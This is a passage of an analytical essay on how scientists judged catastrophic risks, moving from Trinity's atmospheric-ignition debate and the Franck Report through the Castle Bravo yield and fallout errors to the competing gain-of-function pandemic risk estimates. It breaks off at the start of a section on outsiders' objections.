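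Bethe said the disagreement arose because Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's better ones. If so, one of the project's most senior scientists judged a risk to the whole planet without the best available analysis. As at Philip Morris, insiders in the same organisation could honestly disagree because they had read different things.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

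Bethe's "impossible" and Compton's three in a million have the same weakness, since each tells us how likely ignition is only if the reasoning behind it is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate that question from the chance that the reasoning is wrong:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster if argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

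Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The same arithmetic shows how strict Compton's limit was. Suppose the physicists calculated that ignition was impossible, but thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation was seriously flawed. If such a flaw would leave a 1 in 100 chance of ignition, the total risk would be 1 in 100,000, more than three times the limit. To meet the limit, they would have needed reason to think that the chance of ignition was below 0.3% even if the calculation was flawed.

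Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. This is only a rough guide to how often arguments in nuclear physics are flawed. They also distinguish between mistakes in arithmetic, models that leave something out, and background theories that are wrong. Los Alamos physicists made a modelling mistake in 1954, when they overlooked a reaction in a hydrogen bomb and greatly underestimated its yield.

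Wiescher and Langanke note that LA-602 also overlooked a reaction in which neutrons from the bomb strike nitrogen and turn it into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, bomb tests had doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The omission did not affect the conclusion about ignition, which illustrates why a flawed argument need not lead to disaster. Most of the report's assumptions exaggerated the danger, so correcting them would have made ignition look less likely. The serious risk was an unknown reaction that released far more energy.

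Independent arguments are the best protection against this kind of mistake. Bethe offered one in 1946, writing that stars contain the same common elements as air and water and are much hotter than the air around a bomb. If those elements could react quickly at such temperatures, they would already have done so in the stars. He called this supplementary evidence because scientists' knowledge of the temperatures inside stars was itself theoretical.

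It is less clear how strong the case was before Trinity. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the first test had carried more risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make it look safe by comparison. But the astrophysicist Michael Wiescher makes a similar point in Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* (2024). He says the early testers did not know how reliable their models were, although the models turned out to be "pretty good".

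The few outsiders who commented did so too late or knew too little to provide a proper comparison. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning expert on high pressures, wrote to Bethe that an underwater bomb test might ignite the sea, but admitted that he was ignorant of nuclear physics. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the worry in 1975, thirty years after Trinity, and repeated Buck's number. The nearest thing to an independent wartime opinion came from Germany. Albert Speer, the Nazi armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg had not given a final answer when asked whether scientists could control a nuclear chain reaction with absolute certainty. However, Heisenberg was an insider in the rival project, and Speer's account comes from a postwar memoir.

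### Warnings of an arms race

Insiders disagreed more deeply about the danger of an arms race, because no calculation could settle it. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who advised Los Alamos, urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider sharing the technology with all nations, including the Soviet Union, as a basis for international control, but Churchill angrily refused.

In June 1945, seven scientists at Compton's Chicago laboratory argued against an unannounced attack on Japan in what became known as the Franck Report. James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, chaired the committee, which included Leo Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. Their main argument, quoted in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002), was that such an attack would cost the United States support around the world, "precipitate the race of armaments" and make it harder to agree on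 international control. The committee proposed first showing the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place.

Compton forwarded the report to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, with a covering memo that Byers interprets as an attempt to weaken its effect. Four days later, a panel consisting of Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence advised the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed, but sided with those who thought that using the bomb would save American lives and improve the chances of preventing future wars. Both groups wanted to avoid another war, but they disagreed about whether seeing a city destroyed would push other countries towards an agreement or towards building their own bombs.

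Szilard, who had helped persuade the government to start the project in 1939, then drafted a petition to President Truman. The final version, of 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. It also warned that the first country to use the bomb might be responsible for opening "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale".

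Gest, who signed the petition at Oak Ridge and later counted the signatures in the National Archives, reports in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that about 150 scientists signed some version of it. There were 67 signatures on the Chicago version of 17 July, 18 on one dated 13 July, and at least 67 on a separate Oak Ridge text that asked for a demonstration first. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent the papers through a chain of officials. They reached Stimson's office on 1 August, and an assistant filed them. Gest found no sign that Truman ever saw the petition, which the government kept secret until 1958. The gap between what the scientists said privately and what the public heard came from silence about their dissent, whereas tobacco companies publicly denied what their chemists believed.

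The petition's signatories were right that bombs would become much more destructive. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded one about 1,500 times as powerful as the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs combined. The arms race the Franck committee feared also happened. But the Soviet Union already had a bomb project during the war, so the race might have happened even if the United States had not used the bomb on Japan.

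### The Chicago poll

In July 1945 Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought about the use of the bomb. About 150 of some 250 responded, according to Gizmodo. Each chose one of five options, and Daniels sent Compton the counts in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945).

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bombs in the way most effective at bringing a prompt surrender with the fewest American casualties | 23 | 15% |
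| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

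People with opposite views used these numbers to support their cases. Kenneth Nichols, an army officer under Groves, added the first two rows and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. A 1960 magazine report added the second and third rows and found that 72% wanted a demonstration and a new chance to surrender before full use. Both sums are correct, but both include the second and most popular option, in which "military demonstration" could mean anything from bombing an empty naval base to bombing a city.

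The poll is also a limited measure of how insiders judged risk. Daniels asked eight section chiefs to show the questions to "some of the members" of their groups, so the voters were not a random sample. The questions were about what the government should do, so someone who expected an arms race might still have voted for immediate use to end the war. Still, only 15% chose the option closest to what Compton's panel had advised a month earlier, so the panel's advice was a poor guide to what Chicago's scientists wanted.

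### Chicago and Los Alamos

No comparable protest came from Los Alamos, where physicists were assembling the bombs. The notable exception was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team, who left in late 1944. He later explained that he had joined because he feared a German bomb, and saw no reason to stay once he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one. Most of his colleagues had shared that fear, but they kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

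Byers suggests that the pace of work explains the difference between Chicago and Los Alamos. Chicago's scientists had largely solved their main problems by 1944, so they had time to discuss what would happen after the war, while those at Los Alamos were racing to finish. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, said that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined. His testimony supports this explanation, though he gave it about forty years later.

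Nationality cannot explain why scientists at Los Alamos protested less than those in Chicago. European refugees may have trusted governments less than Americans did, but Los Alamos also had plenty of Europeans, including Bethe, Fermi and Teller. Among the Chicago scientists, Franck and Szilard were refugees, but Seaborg was American, and Byers notes that many Americans agreed with the Franck committee. The opinions of the two laboratories' leaders cannot explain the difference either, since Compton and Oppenheimer both advised using the bomb.

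The difference in signatures between Los Alamos and Chicago may partly reflect who had a chance to sign. The army stopped telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos shortly before the test. When Szilard's petition reached Teller, Oppenheimer talked him out of circulating it. The Los Alamos scientists had little opportunity to record their objections and nobody polled them, so the few signatures don't show that they were less worried than their colleagues in Chicago.

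The same army project paid the scientists at Chicago and Los Alamos, so money does not explain the difference between them either. The Chicago scientists may have found it easier to object because their part of the project was nearly finished, while those at Los Alamos would have had to question work they were still doing.

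## Where weapons scientists mispredicted the effects of their own devices

We cannot score how well the Manhattan Project physicists judged the risk of igniting the atmosphere, but we can score their forecasts of yield.

### The Trinity betting pool

Shortly before the Trinity test of July 1945, scientists at Los Alamos bet on its yield. The table compares some of their guesses with the official modern figure of 21,000 tons of TNT. It also includes the test planners' 10 July estimate and a guess by James Conant, who did not bet.

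| Forecaster | Forecast (tons of TNT) | Official yield ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Oppenheimer | 200 or 300 | 105 or 70 |
| George Kistiakowsky, head of the explosives work | about 1,000 | 21 |
| Test planners ("most probable" yield) | 4,000 | 5.3 |
| James Conant | 4,400 | 4.8 |
| Hans Bethe | 8,000 | 2.6 |
| I. I. Rabi, a consultant | 18,000 | 1.2 |
| Edward Teller | 45,000 | 0.5 |

Most of these figures come from the Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory. Science Musings (1992) gives Bethe's guess and the higher figure for Oppenheimer. Kistiakowsky recalled his bet in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Enormous Uncertainties*, and Conant recorded his guess the day after the test in the National Security Archive's *Notes on the "Trinity" Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range*.

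Rabi won, but he chose 18,000 tons only because the low numbers were already taken. The scientists had good reason to hope for a large explosion, yet most of them guessed too low, so wishful thinking does not explain their error. Many doubted that the bomb would work at all, and someone who thought a dud quite likely might bet low even while expecting a working bomb to be powerful. The pool is therefore a poor record of what they calculated. The planners' estimate is a better record, and it was too low by a factor of five. For safety, the planners allowed for up to 20,000 tons, and the bomb slightly exceeded that.

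The first measurements were too low as well. Oppenheimer announced 2,100 tons a few minutes after the explosion, then found a conversion error and raised the figure to 7,000. Enrico Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed and estimated 10,000 tons from how far they moved. *Fermi at Trinity* (2021) calls his result a lower bound.

Researchers still disagree about the yield. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021) put it at 24,800 tons, give or take 2,000, after analysing trinitite, the glass that formed when the fireball melted the desert sand. *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon, 2026) measured caesium and plutonium in four pieces of trinitite from a mineral dealer and got only 9,100 tons, give or take 4,500. Norman and his colleagues say this figure covers only the plutonium core, and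 that fission in the surrounding uranium supplied nearly a third of the bomb's energy. They also assumed that equal shares of the caesium and plutonium ended up in the glass, which they acknowledge makes their estimate too low. Their result therefore doesn't cast doubt on the official total, and Rabi's guess was the closest whether the yield was 21,000 or 24,800 tons.

### Lithium-7 and the yield of Castle Bravo

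In November 1952 the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, Ivy Mike, at Eniwetok Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The device filled a three-storey building. On 1 March 1954 a joint military and scientific task force tested a much lighter design at nearby Bikini Atoll. This test, Castle Bravo, produced the largest American nuclear explosion ever, at 15 megatons (equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT).

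A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing tritium with deuterium, another heavy form of hydrogen. Tritium is scarce and decays within years, so Bravo's designers used a solid compound of lithium and deuterium that makes tritium during the explosion. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6 and 60% was lithium-7. Both can produce tritium when a neutron hits them:

lithium-6 + neutron → tritium + helium + 4.8 MeV

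lithium-7 + neutron → tritium + helium + neutron − 2.5 MeV

The designers counted on the first reaction and treated lithium-7 as practically inert. The second reaction absorbs 2.5 MeV, so a slow neutron cannot cause it. But when deuterium and tritium fuse, they release neutrons of about 14 MeV, which is more than enough. The energy absorbed is also small compared with the 17.6 MeV released when the new tritium fuses. The second reaction releases a neutron too, which can make more tritium or split uranium elsewhere in the bomb. The historian Wellerstein (2013) reports in *Castle Bravo revisited* that fission supplied about 10 of the 15 megatons.

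Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the forecast yield as 5 to 6 megatons, and Los Alamos National Laboratory gives it as 6 to 7. The actual yield was 2.5 times a forecast of 6 megatons. Wellerstein (2014), in *Castle Bravo at 60*, calls this "an error of 250%", but the yield exceeded that forecast by 150%.

It is less clear whether the designers forgot about lithium-7. Lorna Arnold, a historian of the British bomb, wrote that Los Alamos noticed the omission and sent a warning that arrived too late. Wellerstein doubts that the designers overlooked lithium-7, because they were already planning to test a bomb that relied on it. He thinks they were unsure how well it would burn.

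The designers' best estimate was badly wrong, but they had not ruled out a yield as large as the actual one. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, cite a message that Los Alamos sent to the task force's scientific leaders on 18 February 1954. It put the maximum possible yield as high as 15 megatons, a figure "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, assumed an even higher limit when he decided how far away aircraft should stay. These limits contradict Wellerstein, who describes 6 megatons as the maximum predicted yield. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a defence agency, so both had some reason to defend the test, but they cite a dated message and Wellerstein gives no source for his maximum.

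### The rest of the Castle series

Bravo was the first of six Castle tests that spring. The measured yields below come from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the forecasts are the designers' approximate central estimates.

| Test (1954) | Forecast (megatons) | Result (megatons) | Result ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo, 1 March | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Romeo, 27 March | 4 | 11 | 2.8 |
| Koon, 7 April | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
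| Union, 26 April | 3 to 4 | 6.9 | about 2 |
| Yankee, 5 May | 9.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Nectar, 14 May | 1.8 | 1.69 | 0.94 |

The worst forecast was for Koon, the only one of the six that came from the new laboratory at Livermore. Its first stage released neutrons that heated the second stage too early, and the yield was a third of the lowest the designers had predicted. A concrete structure built to measure the blast received about a tenth of the predicted force. The task force cancelled a later test because Koon had shown that the device planned for it would not work as intended.

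On average, the six forecasts were off by a factor of about 2.4. If overestimates and underestimates cancel out, the average result was only 1.1 times the forecast, almost entirely because Koon fell so far short. Four of the other five bombs were more powerful than expected.

Romeo's fuel was natural lithium, more than 90% of it lithium-7, so leaving lithium-7 out of the forecast probably mattered even more than in Bravo. But Union's fuel was highly enriched in lithium-6, and that bomb still produced about twice its forecast yield, so the designers must have misjudged something else as well.

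### The fallout forecast

Within about five hours of the Bravo explosion, dangerous fallout (radioactive debris that drops from the cloud) was landing on the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, about 180 km away. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the main cause was a mistake about where in the cloud the fallout would come from. People often blame the unexpected yield or a change in the wind instead.

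The forecasters assumed the fallout would come from a column 24 km wide that reached the stratosphere, which begins about 18 km above the Marshall Islands. They expected most of the debris that rose higher to stay there, as fine dust had done after the volcano Krakatoa erupted in 1883. Anything that fell from that height at the usual rate of 1.5 km an hour would take at least 12 hours to reach the ground, and by then it would have spread out and lost much of its radioactivity.

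For safety, they counted 12 hours of fallout instead of the usual 6, included smaller particles and widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. But they made all these adjustments within the same model, and none allowed for heavy fallout from the stratosphere.

Bravo's fireball carried about 10 million tons of pulverised coral into the stratosphere. After ten minutes the top of the cloud was 120 km wide and still growing. Some of the grains that landed on Rongelap were half a millimetre across, and grains that large fall much faster than fine dust. Alvin Graves, the task force's scientific director, soon acknowledged that the evidence from Bravo did not support the theory that no significant fallout comes from the stratosphere.

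This theory had seemed plausible because monitors accounted for only about 5% of the debris from the 10.4-megaton Ivy Mike test. Many planners concluded that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere. Wellerstein's simpler explanation is that the wind blew most of the fallout north over open sea, and the monitors measured only what fell to the south.

Mike also made evacuation look unnecessary, though the danger was real. Before that test, the task force moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship. Surveys afterwards found no contamination there, because the fallout happened to go the other way. For Castle, which had a smaller budget, planners decided to avoid evacuating islanders if possible.

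Elbert Pate, the task force's weather officer, was so sure the stratosphere would hold the debris that he suggested relaxing the rule that winds must carry the cloud away from inhabited islands. The task force kept the rule because nobody had proved the theory, but it still left the upper part of the cloud out of its fallout forecast.

### The wind and the size of the bomb

On 31 March 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had shifted and put the islands in the path of the fallout. Nine days later, the task force privately told the Commission that the forecast and actual winds had differed only slightly. The forecast was off by about 10 degrees at the heights that mattered, although the error was in an unfavourable direction. Strauss's explanation has lasted, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017)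 and Wellerstein both repeat it.

Some critics make the more serious accusation that commanders knew the lower winds were blowing towards Rongelap and fired anyway. The worst case considered at the midnight briefing was a light westerly wind about 3 km up. But Kunkle and Ristvet calculate that this wind would carry debris at most about 30 km before it fell into the trade winds, which would blow it back. The weather had been somewhat better a day or two earlier, when the bomb was ready, but the task force had orders not to fire before 1 March.

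Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that fallout would have reached the islands even if Bravo had yielded the 6 megatons its designers expected. They cite the Union test, which was less than half as powerful as Bravo but made a cloud 72 km wide within ten minutes. This is persuasive evidence that some fallout would have reached the islands, but it doesn't show how much. A 6-megaton explosion with the same share of its energy from fission would have produced only 40% as much radioactive material as Bravo did, so the lithium error probably made the exposures considerably worse.

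The official Danger Area around the test site was a rectangle of about 540 by 240 km. Its main purpose was to keep foreign ships and aircraft from learning about the bombs, though many writers have assumed that it marked where fallout might land. For radiation, the task force used a separate wedge-shaped zone that extended about 800 km from the bomb in a direction that depended on the wind. A crew that stayed outside the published rectangle was therefore not necessarily safe.

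### Who was exposed

The task force estimated the following doses of external radiation, which exclude radioactive material that people swallowed or breathed in. It normally limited its own staff to 3.9 roentgens.

| Place | People | Estimated dose (roentgens) |
|---|---|---|
| Rongelap Island | 64 | 130 |
| Ailinginae Atoll (a fishing party from Rongelap) | 18 | 80 |
| Rongerik Atoll (American servicemen) | 28 | 78 |
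| Utirik Atoll | 154 | 17 |
| Ailuk Atoll | 401 | 13 (over a lifetime) |

On Rongelap a white powder covered people's hair and skin. Many of the islanders became nauseous, and over the next few weeks they developed skin burns, lost hair and had abnormal blood counts. Doctors found no signs of acute illness in the people from Utirik. The task force evacuated Rongelap two days after the test and Utirik a day later. It never evacuated Ailuk, although two ships were available and the expected dose there was more than three times the task force's limit for its own staff.

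Histories often say that Bravo overexposed about 665 Marshall Islanders. The five groups in the table add up to exactly 665, so that figure seems to include the 28 Americans and the people of Ailuk.

Before the test, aircraft searched for ships but missed the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon*, which was about 40 km outside the Danger Area. When the boat reached port, the ash still on board was radioactive enough to have given each of the 23 crew members about 100 roentgens. Kunkle and Ristvet reason that each member's total dose was at most 500 roentgens, because a higher dose would have killed the crew.

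The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Brookings attributes his death to radiation poisoning, but American doctors blamed infection from the many transfusions that Japanese doctors gave him. The American doctors worked for organisations with an interest in clearing the test of blame. Even if they were right, he was in hospital because of the fallout.

Officials let the people of Rongelap return in 1957, when radiation there was still about eight times the normal level. The islanders left again in 1985 because they feared Rongelap was unsafe. In 2010 experts at the US National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout from all the tests might account for up to 1.6% of cancers, or about 170 cases, among people living in the Marshall Islands between 1948 and 1970. For Rongelap the estimate was 55%. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the experts attributed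 the doses on the northern atolls almost entirely to Bravo.

### Reconstructing the fallout

Nobody measured most of Bravo's fallout, because it landed in the sea. Within about a year, three groups had drawn fallout maps that matched the measurements from the islands but differed everywhere else. The Air Force assumed that 80% of the radioactivity was in the stem of the cloud and drew a narrow strip. The Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory assumed that about 90% was in the top of the cloud and drew a much wider pattern. The RAND Corporation's map fell in between.

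The Air Force map became the most famous, but Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that it is wrong. After the Yankee test, researchers took water samples across a large area of ocean and found a fallout pattern most like the one on the Navy's map. In 1956 aircraft flew through the clouds of other large explosions and measured radiation 5 to 10 times as intense in the top of the cloud as in the stem. Anyone who used the Air Force map to plan for nuclear war would have underestimated how far heavy fallout can spread. Wellerstein notes that other maps show it reaching 80 to 160 km farther.

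Later surveys support the 1954 measurements on land. A study published in 1994 measured radioactive caesium in soil throughout the Marshall Islands, and the results closely matched the old aerial readings everywhere except at Bikar Atoll.

*Fallout from U.S. Atmospheric Nuclear Tests in New Mexico and Nevada (1945–1962)* (Philippe et al., 2023) combined reconstructed weather with computer models of how particles travel, and estimated that fallout from the Trinity test reached 46 US states, Canada and Mexico within ten days. At Los Alamos, the physicist Joseph Hirschfelder had first raised fallout as a possible problem only six months before the test.

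### Effects that planners discounted

Before the attack on Hiroshima, Los Alamos had a fairly good estimate of the bomb's immediate radiation. In May 1945 Oppenheimer told the army that the radiation would probably kill unshielded people within about a kilometre. But Norman Ramsey, a physicist who helped prepare the bombs for delivery, recalled that the planners expected only ordinary explosion casualties, because they assumed that anyone close enough to suffer radiation damage would have been "killed with a brick first". Thousands of people survived the blast and fire but died of radiation sickness over the following weeks. General Leslie Groves at first dismissed Japanese reports of these deaths as propaganda.

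In the Starfish Prime test of July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 km above the Pacific. The explosion produced a burst of radio energy, called an electromagnetic pulse, that was much stronger than scientists had predicted. Gamma rays from such an explosion knock electrons out of atoms in the upper air, and the electrons emit the pulse as the earth's magnetic field bends their paths. The scientists had left the effect of the magnetic field out of their earlier calculations. The pulse drove some instruments off their scales and put out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 km away.

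Starfish Prime also left a belt of trapped electrons around the earth that damaged several satellites. Scientists knew such a belt could form, because they had deliberately created some with small nuclear tests in 1958. Those faded within weeks, but the new one was far stronger and parts of it lasted for years. In May 1962 President Kennedy had reassured reporters by citing James Van Allen, who had discovered the natural radiation belts and expected no serious effect on them.

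Fire is a more disputed omission. Lynn Eden argued in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that for decades American war planners calculated damage from blast alone, although fire from a large bomb would usually destroy a much greater area. In her example, a 300-kiloton bomb explodes above the Pentagon and sets fire to everything within about 6 to 7 km. She blames a habit the air force formed in the Second World War, when it learned to plan attacks around explosive damage to particular targets. As a result, it paid for research on blast and came to regard fire as unpredictable.

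Eden's critics reply that fire is hard to predict because it depends on weather, terrain and what buildings contain. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but hilly Nagasaki did not. A planner who must guarantee a target's destruction also has reason to count only the damage that is certain. That rule is sensible for choosing how many bombs to use, but not for estimating how many people they would kill. Eden's evidence is therefore strongest where officials used the blast figures as a measure of total destruction.

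### Which errors outsiders could have caught

The fallout error would have been the easiest for outside scientists to catch, because much of the problem did not involve secret bomb designs. A volcanologist could have pointed out that fine ash may circle the world while coarse ash falls near the volcano. Anyone reviewing the Mike results could have asked whether the missing 95% of the debris had landed where nobody was looking.

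Harold Plank, who directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, had seen a warning sign. He reported in July 1953 that some fallout might have come from the top of the cloud, but his colleagues thought such debris would take too long to fall to be dangerous.

However, a simple check by outsiders might have given false reassurance. After Bravo, Air Force officer Norair Lulejian claimed that scaling up the fallout from a small 1951 test in Nevada would have shown the danger to Rongelap. But Navy scientists had done almost exactly that months before Bravo, and their map showed the inhabited atolls well clear of dangerous fallout.

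The test organisers sometimes sought outside advice. In September 1952 they asked oceanographers and engineers, some from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and Harvard, whether Mike could trigger an underwater landslide and a tsunami. The experts could not rule it out but thought the chance too small to justify major changes to the test, and no tsunami followed. This review worked well because the insiders already knew what worried them. Nobody seems to have asked a similar group to examine the theory about the stratosphere.

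Before Starfish Prime, outside astronomers such as Bernard Lovell, who ran Britain's Jodrell Bank observatory, protested that the explosion might disturb the radiation belts. Fire-protection engineers, some of whom had worked on incendiary bombing during the war, could also have challenged the focus on blast. The electromagnetic pulse would have been harder for outsiders to predict, because predicting it required a calculation that the weapons physicists themselves had got wrong.

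Before Bravo, outsiders had almost no chance of catching the lithium-7 error because the composition of the fuel was secret. A nuclear physicist who knew it could have asked about the second reaction. The debris later revealed part of the secret. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, worked out from reports of the ash on the *Lucky Dragon* that fission had supplied much of the bomb's energy. He published his explanation in 1955, a year after the explosion, according to Wellerstein.

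## Gain-of-function virologists and the risk of a laboratory pandemic

The designers of Castle Bravo kept the bomb's fuel secret, so outside physicists could not check their forecast. Virologists who alter influenza viruses, by contrast, publish their results and describe their safety precautions. In 2014 and 2015, one of these virologists and two of his critics published estimates of the risk of a laboratory pandemic in the same journal. They started from the same accident reports, but their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million.

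### The ferret experiments and the funding pause

H5N1 is a bird influenza virus that occasionally infects people. By 2014 about 60% of people with confirmed infections had died, but the virus did not spread easily from person to person. In 2011 two research teams produced versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team at the University of Wisconsin. Both teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a human pandemic and which genetic changes would be a warning sign.

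The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, first asked both teams to leave out details that would let others repeat the work, but in March 2012 it supported publication. One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, voted against releasing Fouchier's full methods and results, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. Another critical article, *A Plea for Caution*, called the risk of an eventual laboratory release "considerable" and recommended restricting the work to a few laboratories with the highest level of security. But Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, report that 22 virologists announced their interest in similar experiments on H7N9, another bird influenza virus.

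In the summer of 2014, the public learned of accidents with anthrax and H5N1 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). That October, the government paused new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza or the coronaviruses SARS and MERS more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Officials identified 18 projects that might involve such experiments.

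### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

Two supporters of the pause published a risk estimate that December. Marc Lipsitch was an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby worked at a health security centre in Baltimore. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied two probabilities:

chance of a pandemic = chance of a laboratory-acquired infection × chance that it spreads widely

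They estimated the chance of an infection from reports to the CDC by laboratories that handled select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most strictly. From 2004 to 2010, workers caught four infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four levels. The registered laboratories operated for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years, so the chance of an infection was about 0.2% per laboratory-year (4 ÷ 2,044).

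For the chance of spread, they cited *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler and colleagues, 2013), whose computer simulation gave about 10% to 20%. Simpler models gave 5% to 60%. Multiplying 0.2% by this wider range gives a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory-year.

A second set of data gave a higher figure. Workers at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases caught three infections in 634,500 hours of work at biosafety level 3 between 1982 and 2003. That is about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year, so the yearly chance of a pandemic would be 0.05% to 0.6% per worker.

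To estimate deaths, Lipsitch and Inglesby used the infection rates of past influenza pandemics, 24% to 38% of the world's population, and assumed that the new virus would kill 1% to 60% of the people it infected. They reported a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but multiplying their inputs gives about 17 million to 1.6 billion. Their estimates of expected deaths ranged from 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year. The 2 million seems to be a mistake, because the estimate of 2,000 only follows if the pandemic kills nearly 20 million people.

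They called the calculation illustrative and gave reasons it might be too high. Most of this work took place in laboratories with more protection than level 3 requires. Vaccines and antiviral drugs might protect the staff, the altered virus might kill fewer than 1% of those it infected, and a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. They also gave reasons it might be too low. The 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at levels 2 and 4, but the four infections come only from level 3, so the level 3 rate must be higher than 0.2%. Some countries also have weaker safety standards than the United States.

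### Fouchier's estimate

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that average accident rates are a poor guide to the risk in a laboratory built for these experiments. In an ordinary level 3 laboratory, people handle viruses in open-fronted cabinets and rely on airflow for protection. His staff worked through gloves attached to airtight boxes, which were kept at low pressure so that any leak would draw air inwards. Only experienced people could enter, and they worked in pairs when handling animals. All had received a vaccine matched to the H5N1 virus, and their antibody levels averaged about 25 times the level that usually protects against seasonal influenza. Anyone exposed to the virus would take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine. Dutch and American government inspectors visited the laboratory.

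He started from the same CDC reports but counted people instead of laboratories, and noted that none of the infections involved a virus. He therefore put the starting rate at less than 1 in 70,000 per person-year, or 1.4 in 100,000. He multiplied this by 0.1 for containment and training, 0.35 for vaccination (which he took to be 65% effective) and 0.2 for antiviral drugs (80% effective):

1.4 in 100,000 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 1 in 10 million per person-year

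Ten people had access to the laboratory, so he expected less than one infection in a million years.

Fouchier then divided the 5% to 60% chance of spread by 100 because vaccinated and treated people would give off less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the virus was adapted to ferrets. This left a chance of 0.00025% to 0.003%. Using the higher figure, he concluded that an infection in his laboratory would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. The ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes Daniel Rozell's observation that this is more than twice the age of the universe.

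### Which factors make the difference

The table breaks down the gap between the two estimates, both expressed per laboratory-year.

| Change that Fouchier made | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counted only infections with viruses | 4 | There were none, which he treated as fewer than one |
| Counted people instead of laboratories | 3.4 | Ten people had access to his laboratory, compared with an average of 34 in the CDC data |
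| Special containment and training | 10 | His assumption |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | Studies of influenza vaccines in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Studies of people exposed to influenza |
| Less virus given off by an infected worker | 100 | His assumption, with references to earlier studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | One contact or none, instead of about 100 in five days |
| Virus adapted to ferrets | 2 | His assumption |

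Together these factors divide the risk by about 39 million. The three round numbers for containment, virus shedding and quarantine contribute a factor of 100,000. Without them, Fouchier's method would give one event every 330,000 years or so. Vaccines and drugs, which researchers have tested in people, reduce the risk only by a factor of 14.

Quarantine and antiviral drugs can reduce the risk only if somebody notices the exposure. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, the two together could reduce the risk at most tenfold, even if they worked perfectly in the other nine cases. Fouchier's calculation used a combined factor of 500. He thought electronic monitoring made an unnoticed exposure unlikely, but that factor would be justified only if fewer than 1 in 500 exposures went unnoticed.

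### The outsiders' objections

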